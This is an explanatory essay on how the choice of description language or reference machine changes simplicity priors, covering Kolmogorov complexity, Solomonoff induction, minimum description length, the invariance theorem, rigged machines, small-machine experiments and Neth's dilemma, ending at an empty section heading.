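# How the choice of description language affects simplicity priors

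## What is a simplicity prior, and where does the language enter?

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive, giving less probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions. Usually each extra bit of length halves the probability. This quantifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, and versions of the prior appear in statistics, computer science and the philosophy of science. The same hypothesis can have a short description in one language and a long one in another, so its probability depends on the choice of language, which has no obvious connection to the world the hypotheses are about.

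*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a safer kind of AI that would rank theories of the world partly by the number of bits needed to express them "in some chosen language". The paper calls the choice of that language an important question but does not settle it.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior odds

Take two rival theories, A and B, and some data D. Each theory has a prior probability, P(A) or P(B), which stands for how plausible it is before the data. Each theory also assigns a probability to the data themselves, P(D|A) or P(D|B), and this number is the theory's likelihood. Bayes' theorem combines them into a posterior probability, the plausibility of the theory once the data are in:

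$$P(A|D) = \frac{P(D|A)\,P(A)}{P(D)}$$

The same formula holds for B, with the same P(D) underneath. Dividing one by the other makes P(D) cancel, which is convenient, since P(D) is a sum over every theory anybody might consider and is usually hopeless to calculate. The odds form remains:

$$\frac{P(A|D)}{P(B|D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D|A)}{P(D|B)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds favor hypothesis A over hypothesis B by 1,024 to 1, and the data are 128 times as probable under B as under A, then the posterior odds favor A by 8 to 1. Counting in bits is often easier, because one bit is a factor of two and multiplication becomes addition. In bits, A starts with a lead of 10, loses 7, and keeps 3.

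Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that Bayes' theorem follows from the axioms of probability and is no more open to dispute than they are. But the axioms do not supply the priors, which can depend on the description language. The likelihood P(D|A) is part of theory A and stays the same however A is written down, so the language can affect the posterior odds only through the prior odds.

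### Why a length in bits is a probability

A code assigns each item a string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword. To turn lengths into probabilities, we need a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses a three-letter alphabet to illustrate a code without this property, where a is 0, b is 10 and c is 01. A reader who receives 010 cannot tell whether the sender meant "ab" or "ca". Changing c to 11 makes the code prefix-free, so the reader always knows where each codeword ends. Programming languages can also be prefix-free, for instance if every valid program must finish with a halt statement.

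Now imagine somebody tossing a fair coin and writing down 0 or 1 after each toss. The chance that the tosses begin by spelling out one particular codeword of L bits is a half multiplied by itself L times, or $2^{-L}$. Two different codewords of a prefix-free code can never both begin the same run of tosses, since one would then have to be the beginning of the other. So these events exclude one another, and their probabilities add up to at most 1:

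$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1$$

This is the Kraft inequality, and it lets us read the lengths of a prefix-free code as probabilities. The letters a, b and c, at 1, 2 and 2 bits, get probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. (If the probabilities sum to less than 1, the remainder is not assigned to any hypothesis, and the odds between hypotheses do not change.) Conversely, for any list of probabilities, there is a prefix-free code that gives an item of probability $P$ a codeword of $-\log_2 P$ bits, rounded up to a whole number. Choosing a code is therefore equivalent to choosing a prior, apart from the rounding.

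A description language is a fixed rule that determines which strings of symbols describe which hypotheses, and therefore how long each description is. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it more abstractly, as any assignment of lengths that satisfies the Kraft inequality. In every such language, at most $2^k$ hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so no language can make every hypothesis simple.

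Anyone who uses description length as a prior has to fix the language before seeing the data. Grünwald notes that once a sequence of random coin tosses has been observed, one can always devise a code that represents that sequence by the single digit 1. Such a code compresses the data, but we learn nothing about them from it.

### Fifteen bits from the language alone

Suppose that in language 1 the shortest description of theory A takes 100 bits and that of theory B takes 110. The prior odds are $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-110}$, which is 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. In language 2, which is just as legitimate, A takes 108 bits and B takes 103. Now the prior odds are 32 to 1 in favour of B. Add the data from the earlier calculation, which are 128 times as probable under B:

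| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of A | 100 bits | 108 bits |
| Length of B | 110 bits | 103 bits |
| Prior odds | 1,024 to 1 for A | 32 to 1 for B |
| Likelihood ratio | 128 to 1 for B | 128 to 1 for B |
| Posterior odds | 8 to 1 for A | 4,096 to 1 for B |

Changing the language shifts the odds by 15 bits, a factor of 32,768, and the data do not reduce this difference. Two people who each use one of the two languages therefore favor different theories, even though they agree on every observation and on what each theory predicts.

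The odds depend only on the difference between the two lengths. If language 2 had added 8 bits to both theories, the odds would have stayed at 1,024 to 1. They shifted because A grew by 8 bits while B shrank by 7. This could happen if language 1 had a built-in symbol for a notion that A uses constantly, and language 2 had one for a notion that B uses. The numbers here are invented, and nothing so far shows how large the effect is for languages that people would actually use.

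### Programs as descriptions

The most general description language is a programming language, in which a description of an object is a program that prints it. A universal machine is a computer that can run every program of any other computer, given an encoding of that computer. The universal machine that a theorist chooses for measuring program lengths is the reference machine. There are infinitely many candidates, because a machine can be encoded as a string of bits in infinitely many ways.

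The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, K(x) for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U output x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\mathrm{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, so their complexity is low. The random number has no shorter description than its own digits. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it fits too many numbers to identify any one of them. For a theory rather than a string, K is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities the theory gives to observations. No program can compute K for every object, but the length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x).

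Ray Solomonoff, who published his theory of inductive inference in 1964, built a method of prediction on this foundation. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output agrees with the data so far, gives each the weight $2^{-\mathrm{length}}$, and averages their predictions. In symbols, the probability of seeing data that begin with x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

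where the star means that the output may continue after x, and where the sum leaves out programs that merely add idle bits to a program already on the list. M(x) is also the chance that the reference machine prints x when its input comes from coin tosses.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weights, which favour short programs, from an assumption of indifference. Suppose every string of 110 bits has the same probability, theory A corresponds to a program of 100 bits, and theory B needs all 110. A's program ignores any bits after its first 100, so each of the 1,024 ways of filling the last 10 bits gives a string that behaves as A. Only one string behaves as B. Counting alone therefore gives the odds of 1,024 to 1 from language 1. This makes the preference for simplicity seem less arbitrary, but the argument assigns equal probability to strings on one particular machine. On the machine of language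 2, where B's program has 103 bits and A's has 108, the same count gives B 32 strings for every one that goes to A.

Rathmanner and Hutter nonetheless describe the closely related prior $2^{-K}$ as "completely objective", which seems to conflict with their own remark that what is simple on one universal machine may not be simple on another. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues the opposite, with a theorem that for any finite set of hypotheses, the relative probabilities in a Solomonoff prior depend entirely on the description language. The invariance theorem gives both positions some support, because it limits how much a description's length can differ between any two given universal machines, but the limit depends on the machines.

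### Minimum description length

Statisticians who want something they can compute generally use a more modest relative, the principle of minimum description length, or MDL. In its simplest version, as Grünwald presents it, the statistician picks the hypothesis H that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D|H)$$

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number that describe the data with the hypothesis's help. Fitting a curve to scattered points shows the trade-off. A polynomial with many coefficients takes many bits to state, but it passes close to the points and leaves only small errors to record. A straight line is cheap to state and leaves large ones. The smallest total usually falls somewhere in between.

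Grünwald argues that the only reasonable code for the second term is the one with $L(D|H) = -\log_2 P(D|H)$. Minimising the total then maximises $2^{-L(H)} \times P(D|H)$, the prior times the likelihood. In the running example, suppose the data take 50 bits to encode given A and 43 given B, a 7-bit difference that matches the likelihood ratio of 128. In language 1 the totals are 150 bits for A and 153 for B, so MDL selects A. In language 2 they are 158 and 146, so it selects B. Solomonoff's method would keep both theories and average them, but MDL selects only one, and here the change of language changes which one. Grünwald doesn't claim that simpler models are more likely to be true. He defends preferring them as a strategy that can work even if the world is complicated, but the strategy still needs a value for L(H).

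No single choice of code stands out for L(H). Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so that the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also notes how much freedom there is in specifying a two-part code. That freedom includes details that hardly look like a choice of language, such as how finely to round a model's parameters. One of Grünwald's examples is the Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few. If it depends on the last three bits, the chain has eight parameters, one for each pattern those bits can form. With 1,000 observations, recording each parameter as finely as the data could ever require takes about 10 bits, while coarser rounding takes about 5. The eight parameters therefore take roughly 80 bits or 40. A chain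 that uses only the last bit has two parameters, which take 20 bits or 10. The three-bit chain's description is therefore 60 bits longer than the one-bit chain's under the finer code, but only 30 bits longer under the coarser one. Grünwald argues for the coarser code on the grounds that it makes the total description shorter.

How much the choice of language matters depends partly on what the learner is for. Yang and colleagues state a standard guarantee that, with probability $1-\delta$, a rule that fits all n training examples without error has an error rate of at most $(L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$ on fresh examples from the same source, where L is the rule's length in bits. Suppose for the moment that A and B are two such rules, with 10,000 examples and $\delta$ at 5%. The upper bounds are then 0.72% for A and 0.79% for B in language 1, and 0.78% and 0.74% in language 2, so the language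 barely affects the guarantee. Yet MDL still selects A in one language and B in the other, and Yang and colleagues stress that two rules with comparable guarantees may disagree on cases unlike those in training. The choice of language is therefore a concern for someone who wants to know which theory is true, but much less so for someone who only wants good predictions on more of the same kind of data.

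### Machines, vocabularies and wordings

So far, "language" has mostly meant the computer that runs the programs. The length of a theory is then the length of its shortest program, which depends only on the computer and not on how skillfully anyone programs it.

In logic and formula-fitting, the language is the set of predicates, connectives or mathematical operators that a theorist may use without defining them. *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding* (2021) describes a system whose prior gives smaller sets of logical axioms higher probability. One of its examples has two axioms, that a certain object is a novel and that all novels are books. It follows that the object is a book, and because the prior applies only to axioms, this further fact doesn't lower the theory's prior probability. A theorist could convey the same information with different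 axioms and get a different prior probability. The system restricts which theories count as valid, partly to reduce the number of logically equivalent versions.

With ordinary text, the language is English or French together with the particular words someone chose. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Adding up $-\log_2$ of these probabilities gives the sentence's length in bits. A paraphrase will generally have a different length. At an illustrative five bits per token, three unnecessary one-token words would be enough to produce the 15-bit shift between A and B. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows theories in either natural or formal language, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also aims to use both, so the choice of language may arise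 in more than one of these forms within a single system.

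## How far apart can two languages be?

An object's description lengths in two universal languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the languages but not on the object. This result is called the invariance theorem. Solomonoff found it first, in 1960, and Kolmogorov found it independently. Kolmogorov (1968) makes it the fundamental theorem of his theory of complexity in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 article.

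The proof only needs an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run another machine's programs. Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, there is a string i such that U, on reading i followed by any program p for V, does exactly what V would do with p. Now take an object x and its shortest program on V, which has $K_V(x)$ bits, and put i in front of it. The combined string is a program for U, and it prints x. The shortest program for x on U may be shorter than this one but cannot be longer, so

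$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{V \to U}$$

where $c_{V \to U}$ is the length of i. The same interpreter works for every x, which is why the constant doesn't depend on the object. Swapping the machines gives the other half of the theorem:

$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c_{U \to V}$$

These two numbers are the translation constants between U and V, one for each direction, and they can differ greatly. The proof also applies to theories, because an interpreter reproduces whatever V computes, including the probabilities a theory assigns to observations. It also applies to Solomonoff's weighted sum over programs, because every program for V becomes a program for U that is $c_{V \to U}$ bits longer. $M_U(x)$ is therefore at least $2^{-c_{V \to U}}$ times $M_V(x)$.

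Kolmogorov's own version is slightly more general because V can be any method of programming, universal or not. If V cannot simulate U, only the first inequality holds, and descriptions in V may be longer than those in U with no fixed limit on the difference.

As objects become more complex, the ratio of their complexity values on two machines approaches 1, but the theorem doesn't require the difference in bits to shrink. The difference is what matters for a prior. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, write that the values "will converge at the limit", which is true of the ratio but not necessarily of the difference.

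### From lengths to odds

On machine U, the logarithm of the prior odds in favour of theory A over theory B is $K_U(B) - K_U(A)$ bits. On V it is $K_V(B) - K_V(A)$. Subtract the second from the first and group the terms by theory:

$$[K_U(B) - K_V(B)] + [K_V(A) - K_U(A)]$$

The first bracket is at most $c_{V \to U}$ and the second at most $c_{U \to V}$. If the odds move in B's favour instead, the constants trade places and the total is the same. So a change of machine can shift the log prior odds between two theories by at most

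$$c_{U \to V} + c_{V \to U}$$

In the earlier example, switching from language 1 to language 2 made A 8 bits longer and B 7 bits shorter. The constant for translating from language 1 into language 2 must therefore be at least 8 bits, and the constant for translating back must be at least 7. The 15-bit shift between A and B is the largest that constants of exactly 8 and 7 would allow.

The bound also guarantees that A is shorter than B on V if A is shorter on U by more than the sum of the two constants. With constants of 8 and 7, a lead of 16 bits would survive the change of language, but A's lead in language 1 was only 10 bits, so it might not.

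### A machine rigged for one string

For a given pair of machines the constants are fixed, but across all pairs they have no upper limit. To see this, take an ordinary universal machine U and pick a favourite string s whose shortest program on U has 1,000 bits. Build a new machine V with two rules:

- The program 0 prints s.
- The program 1p, for any p, runs p on U.

V is universal, since it can run everything U can. Its programs are prefix-free if U's are, because the program 0 is not a prefix of any program that starts with 1. The shortest program for every string other than s is exactly one bit longer on V than on U, while the shortest program for s shrinks from 1,000 bits to 1.

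Suppose another string t also takes 1,000 bits on U, so the prior odds between s and t are even. On V, s takes 1 bit and t takes 1,001, so the odds are $2^{1000}$ to 1 in favour of s. The translation constants account for this change in the odds. An interpreter that lets V run U's programs is just the digit 1, so $c_{U \to V}$ is one bit. An interpreter that lets U run V's programs has to contain s in some form, so $c_{V \to U}$ is at least 999 bits. If s took a million bits on U, $c_{V \to U}$ would be about a million.

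Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe the complexity of s in such a case as "buried" inside the machine. Measured only by program length on V, s is as simple as a string can be.

Rigging affects predictions as well. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that, after a short sequence of observations x, one can always choose a universal machine that predicts any given continuation y. The machine V does this if s is x followed by y. Half of all coin-toss inputs to V start with 0 and print s, and the other half behave like inputs to U. The probability that V gives to y after x is therefore at least

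$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + M_U(x)/2} = \frac{1}{1 + M_U(x)}$$

If U gives a sequence x a probability of 1 in 1,000, then V predicts y with about 99.9% confidence, whatever y is.

The trick extends to any finite list. To rank the strings $s_1$ to $s_n$ in any chosen order of simplicity, one can give $s_1$ the program 0, $s_2$ the program 10, $s_3$ the program 110, and so on, up to n−1 ones followed by a zero for $s_n$. Every ordinary program then gets n ones in front of it. The listed strings have complexities of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n bits, because the ordinary programs are now all at least n bits long and can't provide anything shorter. The complexity of every unlisted string rises by n bits. So one can put any ten strings, or the programs of any ten theories, in any order by adding ten bits to the complexity of everything else. Longer codewords would space the ten further apart, and by choosing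 the lengths one can bring the odds between them as close to any chosen values as whole numbers of bits allow. This fits with the theorem from *The Relativity of Induction* about finite sets of hypotheses.

No machine can do the same for all strings at once. The new machine still has fixed translation constants with U, so any two strings whose complexities on U are far enough apart keep the same order of complexity on the new machine.

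Rathmanner and Hutter regard machines like V as a "philosophical nuisance", because nobody could build one without knowing s beforehand. Few people would measure simplicity on V, but the theorem applies equally to V and U. To learn how much ordinary choices matter, we need to know how large the constants are between languages that somebody might use.

### How large are the constants in practice?

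In the same article, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constants "without explicit arbitrariness", but he guessed that reasonable choices of language would give estimates of complexity that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. In the English translation, the estimates will "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", but the Russian original, Kolmogorov (1965), *Три подхода к определению понятия «количество информации»*, has the opposite verb, "расходящимся", meaning "diverging".

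Kolmogorov gave no calculation to support this. His purpose, unlike ours, was to argue that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. People at Moscow State University had tried to guess how literary texts continue, and their results gave an upper estimate of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. At one bit per character, a novel of three million characters has a complexity of about three million bits, so he could reasonably ignore an uncertainty of 300 bits, or one part in ten thousand. He also said that his theory was meant for quantities so large that the constants are negligible, and that it is meaningless to ask how much information the digits 0110 contain about the digits 1100.

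A shift of 300 bits in a prior over theories multiplies the odds by $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, whether the theories are a thousand bits long or a billion. The shift affects prediction less. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives a bound on a Bayesian predictor's total squared error that grows only with the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's prior weight, so 300 bits add a multiple of 300 to the bound.

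Very small interpreters exist, so Kolmogorov's "hundreds" seems plausible for languages designed to be minimal. The computer scientist John Tromp devised binary lambda calculus, a programming language in which programs are strings of bits and the only operations are defining a function and applying one. His interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, is 232 bits long. This shows that instructions for reading and running a complete universal language can fit into a few hundred bits, though 232 bits is not a translation constant between two different languages, because the interpreter is written in the language it interprets. If two different minimal languages could each interpret the other in 232 bits, switching between them could shift log odds by at most 464 bits, or a factor of roughly $10^{140}$.

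Everyday programming languages have more rules, so interpreters for them are generally much longer. Even a trivial program can vary by a hundred bits. Rathmanner and Hutter's loop for printing a thousand 9s, in the style of the language C, is

`for(i=0;i<1000;i++) printf("9");`

and has 32 characters. At seven bits per character that makes 224 bits. In Python, `print("9"*1000)` does the same job in 15 characters, or 105 bits. Neither is necessarily the shortest program in its language, so the 119-bit gap is only an illustration. Much of it comes from the way C writes loops, so it would affect the odds only between theories that need different numbers of loops.

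An interpreter's length is also a worst-case figure. The interpreter has to run every program in the other language, including programs that use features irrelevant to A and B. Rewriting only A and B in the new language might add just a few bits to each. So a limit of 464 bits is compatible with an actual shift of 15 bits, or of none. To find the actual shift, we would need the exact complexities of A and B in both languages, which are uncomputable in general.

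### Ranking short strings with small machines

Hector Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye, Fernando Soler-Toscano and others have tried to get at actual differences by another route, for strings of a few bits. They use the coding theorem, which connects a string's complexity with how often a machine prints it when fed random programs. Let m(s) be Solomonoff's M(s) restricted to programs that print s and then stop. Then

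$$K(s) = -\log_2 m(s) + O(1)$$

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below some constant for all strings. A string that many programs print therefore also has a short program. The constant in this theorem depends on the machine as well, which is awkward for strings of only a few bits.

Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran a large collection of tiny machines, each with its own built-in rules, and counted the outputs, instead of running random programs on one universal machine. The string 1011 made up about 3.3 in every 1,000 outputs, which gives an estimated complexity of 8.3 bits. The string 10111011, which is 1011 twice, made up fewer than 5 in 10 million, which gives 21 bits. If different kinds of machine produce similar frequencies, the choice between them matters little for these strings.

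An early experiment of this sort, in *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), compared Turing machines with cellular automata. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape of 0s and 1s. At each step a table of rules tells it what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own value and those of its neighbours. Delahaye and Zenil describe the comparison for strings of three bits. It covers all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 automata in which a cell looks only at itself and its immediate neighbours. Each machine ran for 30 steps, once from a background of 0s and once from a background of 1s. These are some of the frequencies, of which only the ratios within a column matter here:

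| String | Turing machines | Cellular automata |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.435 | 0.012 |
| 101 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 011 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 110 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Delahaye and Zenil call the two rankings strongly correlated "in spite of certain crossings". For example, the Turing machines print 011 more often than 001, while the automata print 001 more often. To remove such crossings, they group strings that can be turned into each other by reversing them, swapping their 0s and 1s, or both, reasoning that these operations should not change complexity. The groups have exactly the same order for both kinds of machine.

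That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three-bit strings form only three groups, represented by 000, 010 and 001, which can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. Comparing ranks also leaves out the size of a preference, which matters as much as its direction to someone who wants a prior. In the table, both kinds of machine put 111 ahead of 001, but the Turing machines do so by 145 to 1 and the automata by 3 to 1. The odds differ by between 5 and 6 bits, for strings that are themselves 3 bits long.

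Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, widened the comparison to three kinds of machine and to strings of four to seven bits. They took 2,000 of the nearly three million Turing machines with three states, and 2,000 of the 65,536 automata with a slightly larger neighbourhood. The third kind was the Post tag system, which repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and appends others that depend on what it deleted. Tag systems have no standard list, so Zenil and Delahaye generated 2,000 sets of rules at random. They compared the rankings by Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, and reported finding correlations. They mainly wanted to know whether strings have similar frequencies in data from the physical world, such as DNA sequences and photographs.

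Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, which covered the Turing machines with five states and two symbols. There are about 27 trillion such machines. The team used symmetries to avoid running many of them, but the computation still took 18 days on 25 processors. They stopped each machine after 500 steps. This limit seems to have missed few machines that would have halted, since in a trial with about 12 billion machines only 50 halted between step 500 and step 5,000. The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits.

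The Spearman correlation between this ranking and an earlier one from four-state machines, which had produced 1,832 strings, was 0.93. The four-state frequencies accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the five-state frequencies. The six-bit strings 000100 and 101001 swapped places, at ranks 77 and 85, and 20 strings moved by 600 places or more. All 20 had been tied in the four-state ranking, so much of that movement may just reflect the finer detail of the larger experiment.

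These correlations are impressive, but they come from comparing machines within one language. A four-state machine is a five-state machine that never enters its fifth state, and both experiments use the same rule format and read the output in the same way. The authors acknowledge that they could have compared two different types of machine but did not. String length probably contributes to the agreement too, because short strings are much more frequent than long ones in both experiments, so ranking by length alone would reproduce part of the order. The result shows that the method gives stable answers as the machines get bigger. Evidence about a change of language has to come from the comparisons between Turing machines, automata and tag systems.

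Those comparisons are some evidence of agreement between languages. The translation constants alone would permit almost any ordering of strings this short, yet machines that work quite differently still tend to rank strings like 111 above strings like 001. But all three kinds of machine only manipulate 0s and 1s, so the experiments do not test languages with different built-in notions, the kind of difference that could explain the shift between A and B.

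## Does evidence remove the difference between reference machines?

Evidence eventually removes the difference for pure prediction, as long as the predictor is an ideal Solomonoff inductor and some program can simulate the source of the data. Two such predictors on different reference machines end up with nearly the same probabilities, and the worse machine can add only a limited amount of total error. The guarantee is weaker for predictors that a computer could run, and it can fail altogether for an agent whose choices determine which data it sees.

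### Dominance and Solomonoff's error bound

The interpreter argument gave $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$ for every string x, where c is the translation constant from V to U. One prior dominates another if it assigns every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the other assigns. Because the argument also works with the machines swapped, any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other.

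To see what this means for prediction, take logarithms. A predictor's log loss on one observation is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a coin-flip guess costs 1 bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The losses on a whole sequence add up to $-\log_2$ of the sequence's probability, hence

$$-\log_2 M_U(x) \le -\log_2 M_V(x) + c$$

The predictor on U never falls more than c bits behind the predictor on V, however long the sequence. If c is 1,000 bits and there are a million observations, the gap averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation.

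The same reasoning applies when comparing $M_U$ with μ, the true source of the data. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, group the programs of U by their opening codeword, which specifies the other machine that U imitates. If the coin tosses spell the codeword for a machine that generates data as μ does, U also generates data that way. So $M_U(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest such codeword. As Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, the predictor's log loss is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than that of someone who knew the true source.

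Solomonoff's bound converts these bits into squared error. Suppose the data are 0s and 1s. On each observation, the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 1 is at most (ln 2)/2 times the expected extra log loss. (The inequality in Li and Teng has ln 2, because they add the squared differences for both symbols, which are equal.) Summing over all observations gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(M(1|x_{<t}) - \mu(1|x_{<t}))^2\big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

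where $x_{<t}$ stands for the data before observation t, and the expectation is over data from μ.

The factor (ln 2)/2 is about 0.35. Changing the machine can raise K(μ) by at most the translation constant, so each bit of the constant can raise the limit on total squared error by about 0.35 units, where one unit is the error from being practically certain of the wrong answer once. If theory A from the earlier example is the true source, the limit is 34.7 units in language 1, where A takes 100 bits, and 37.4 in language 2, where it takes 108. A constant of 1,000 bits can raise the limit by about 347 units.

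Whether 347 units is a lot depends on how much data there will be. It is negligible for an instrument that records a billion bits. But with only 200 observations the bound is uninformative, because the total squared error over 200 predictions can't exceed 200 units.

### When the errors fall

Because their total is finite, the expected errors must approach zero, but the bound does not determine when they fall. Suppose machine U gives an endless run of zeros a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the true source prints only zeros. The predictor based on U loses about 10 bits in total, most of them early on. Now let V be the machine rigged for one string, except that its program 0 prints a million zeros and then ones forever.

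Over the first million observations, the predictor on V loses only about 1 bit in total, because half of its prior probability is on the program 0, which has been right every time. It then predicts a 1 with 99.9% confidence, but the next observation is another 0, and it loses about 10 bits at once. Its total loss is about 11 bits. Changing the machine therefore added one bit to the total and delayed nearly all of the loss until observation 1,000,001. We could have used a trillion instead of a million.

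### How predictions merge while the odds stay apart

Predictions made using the two languages can converge even though data never reduce the 15-bit shift between theories A and B. After the first batch of data, A led by 3 bits in language 1 and B led by 12 bits in language 2. If three more batches each favour B by another 7 bits, B leads by 18 bits in language 1 and by 33 in language 2. The gap is still 15 bits, but B's probability is above 99.999% in both languages, so the predictions are almost identical. This requires A and B to predict different data. If they are observationally equivalent, no data can change either lead, and the disagreement about which theory is more probable remains.

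A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins applies to any two people whose priors give probability zero to exactly the same events. Before seeing any data, each of them is certain that their largest disagreement about any future event will shrink to zero as they observe the same data. Solomonoff priors meet this condition because they dominate each other, although they first need a small adjustment because their probabilities can add up to less than 1. On some sequences, two Solomonoff priors never come to agree, but a computable source produces such sequences with probability zero.

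### Three definitions of a universal prior

So far the universal prior has been the distribution of a machine's output when the machine is fed with coin tosses. A second definition uses a universal mixture, which is a weighted average of all the sources that a program can approximate from below, by computing ever better lower estimates of their probabilities. Each weight is positive and can also be approximated from below. A third definition counts any source in this class as a universal prior if it dominates all the others.

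Wood and colleagues prove that the machine definition and the mixture definition give the same set of priors, so every mixture with admissible weights is the prior of some universal machine. This holds even when one puts 99% of the weight on a favourite computable source and spreads the remaining 1% over everything else. Young also proves that a weighted average of the priors of all universal machines is itself the prior of some universal machine, so averaging over machines replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights.

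The third definition admits more priors. To show this, Wood and colleagues take a dominant prior, give the first symbol even odds of being 0 or 1, and halve the original probability of every longer string. The new prior still dominates everything in the class, with a constant half as large. But no universal machine has this prior, because a universal machine can imitate a machine that never prints anything, so its probabilities of printing 0 first and 1 first add up to less than 1. The difference doesn't affect convergence, since the convergence proofs use only dominance. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the narrower definitions have any advantage for induction.

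### Neth's dilemma

After ten zeros, most people would expect an eleventh. In Python, the program `while True: print(0)` prints zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a longer program with a counter. But on another universal machine, "ten zeros, then ones" could be a primitive, and "zeros forever" would need the longer program. Simplicity priors based on the two machines can therefore favor different predictions for the eleventh digit. Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue" relies on the same freedom to choose which concepts are primitive.

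Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply that predictions based on different reference machines will converge as evidence accumulates. A separate objection is that no program can compute a Solomonoff prior. Defenders reply that programs can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2022) argues that these replies undermine each other, because computable approximations need not converge.

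His argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, which shows that every computable prior p rules out some computable sequence D in advance. The first digit of D is 0. Each later digit is 1 if p gives a 1 a probability below a half after the digits so far, and 0 otherwise. D is computable because p is. Since p never gives the next digit of D a probability above a half, it gives the first n digits a probability of at most $2^{-(n-1)}$, and the whole sequence a probability of zero.

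So no computable prior dominates all computable sources. But *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* explains that, among the priors a program can only approximate from below, at least one dominates the whole class.

Two computable approximations can differ in the machine they use or in how they cut the search short. Each rules out its own sequence, but either may give positive probability to the sequence that the other rules out, and then the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies. Neth illustrates this with the fair-coin prior, for which Putnam's recipe produces a sequence of zeros. A second prior puts half its weight on the fair coin and half on "zeros forever". After ten zeros, the second prior gives another zero a probability of about 99.95%, while the fair-coin prior still gives it 50%. If the zeros continue, the probability that all future digits are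 zeros approaches 1 under the second prior but stays at zero under the fair-coin prior. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

Convergence is guaranteed only with a prior that nobody can compute, so a defender of simplicity priors who adopts a usable one can no longer claim that evidence will eventually remove the effect of the choice of machine.

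One solution would be to accept only approximations that rule out the same events. Neth replies that these priors would all exclude certain computable sequences from the start, although Solomonoff induction was meant to assume nothing beyond computability. An anonymous referee suggested instead that a person's real prior is the uncomputable one and the approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth agrees that this would work if anybody could hold such a prior, but doubts that a physical system can.

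The argument proves that convergence is not guaranteed, but not that approximations will usually disagree. If two computable priors both give the true source a positive weight w, each has a total squared error of at most (ln 2)/2 times $\log_2(1/w)$, so both converge on the truth and hence on each other. Lasting disagreement requires a source that at least one of them leaves out. A powerful approximation is unlikely to encounter its sequence D by chance, since the recipe for D runs the approximation at every step in order to contradict it. Weak approximations leave out much more ordinary sources, as the fair-coin prior shows.

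The first part of the dilemma also helps the defender less than it seems to. Neth accepts long-run convergence only for the sake of argument, and notes that it provides no reason to expect a zero after just ten zeros. He also sets aside another form of language dependence, which arises because someone must first encode the world as a string of bits.

### What a change of machine does to learned predictors

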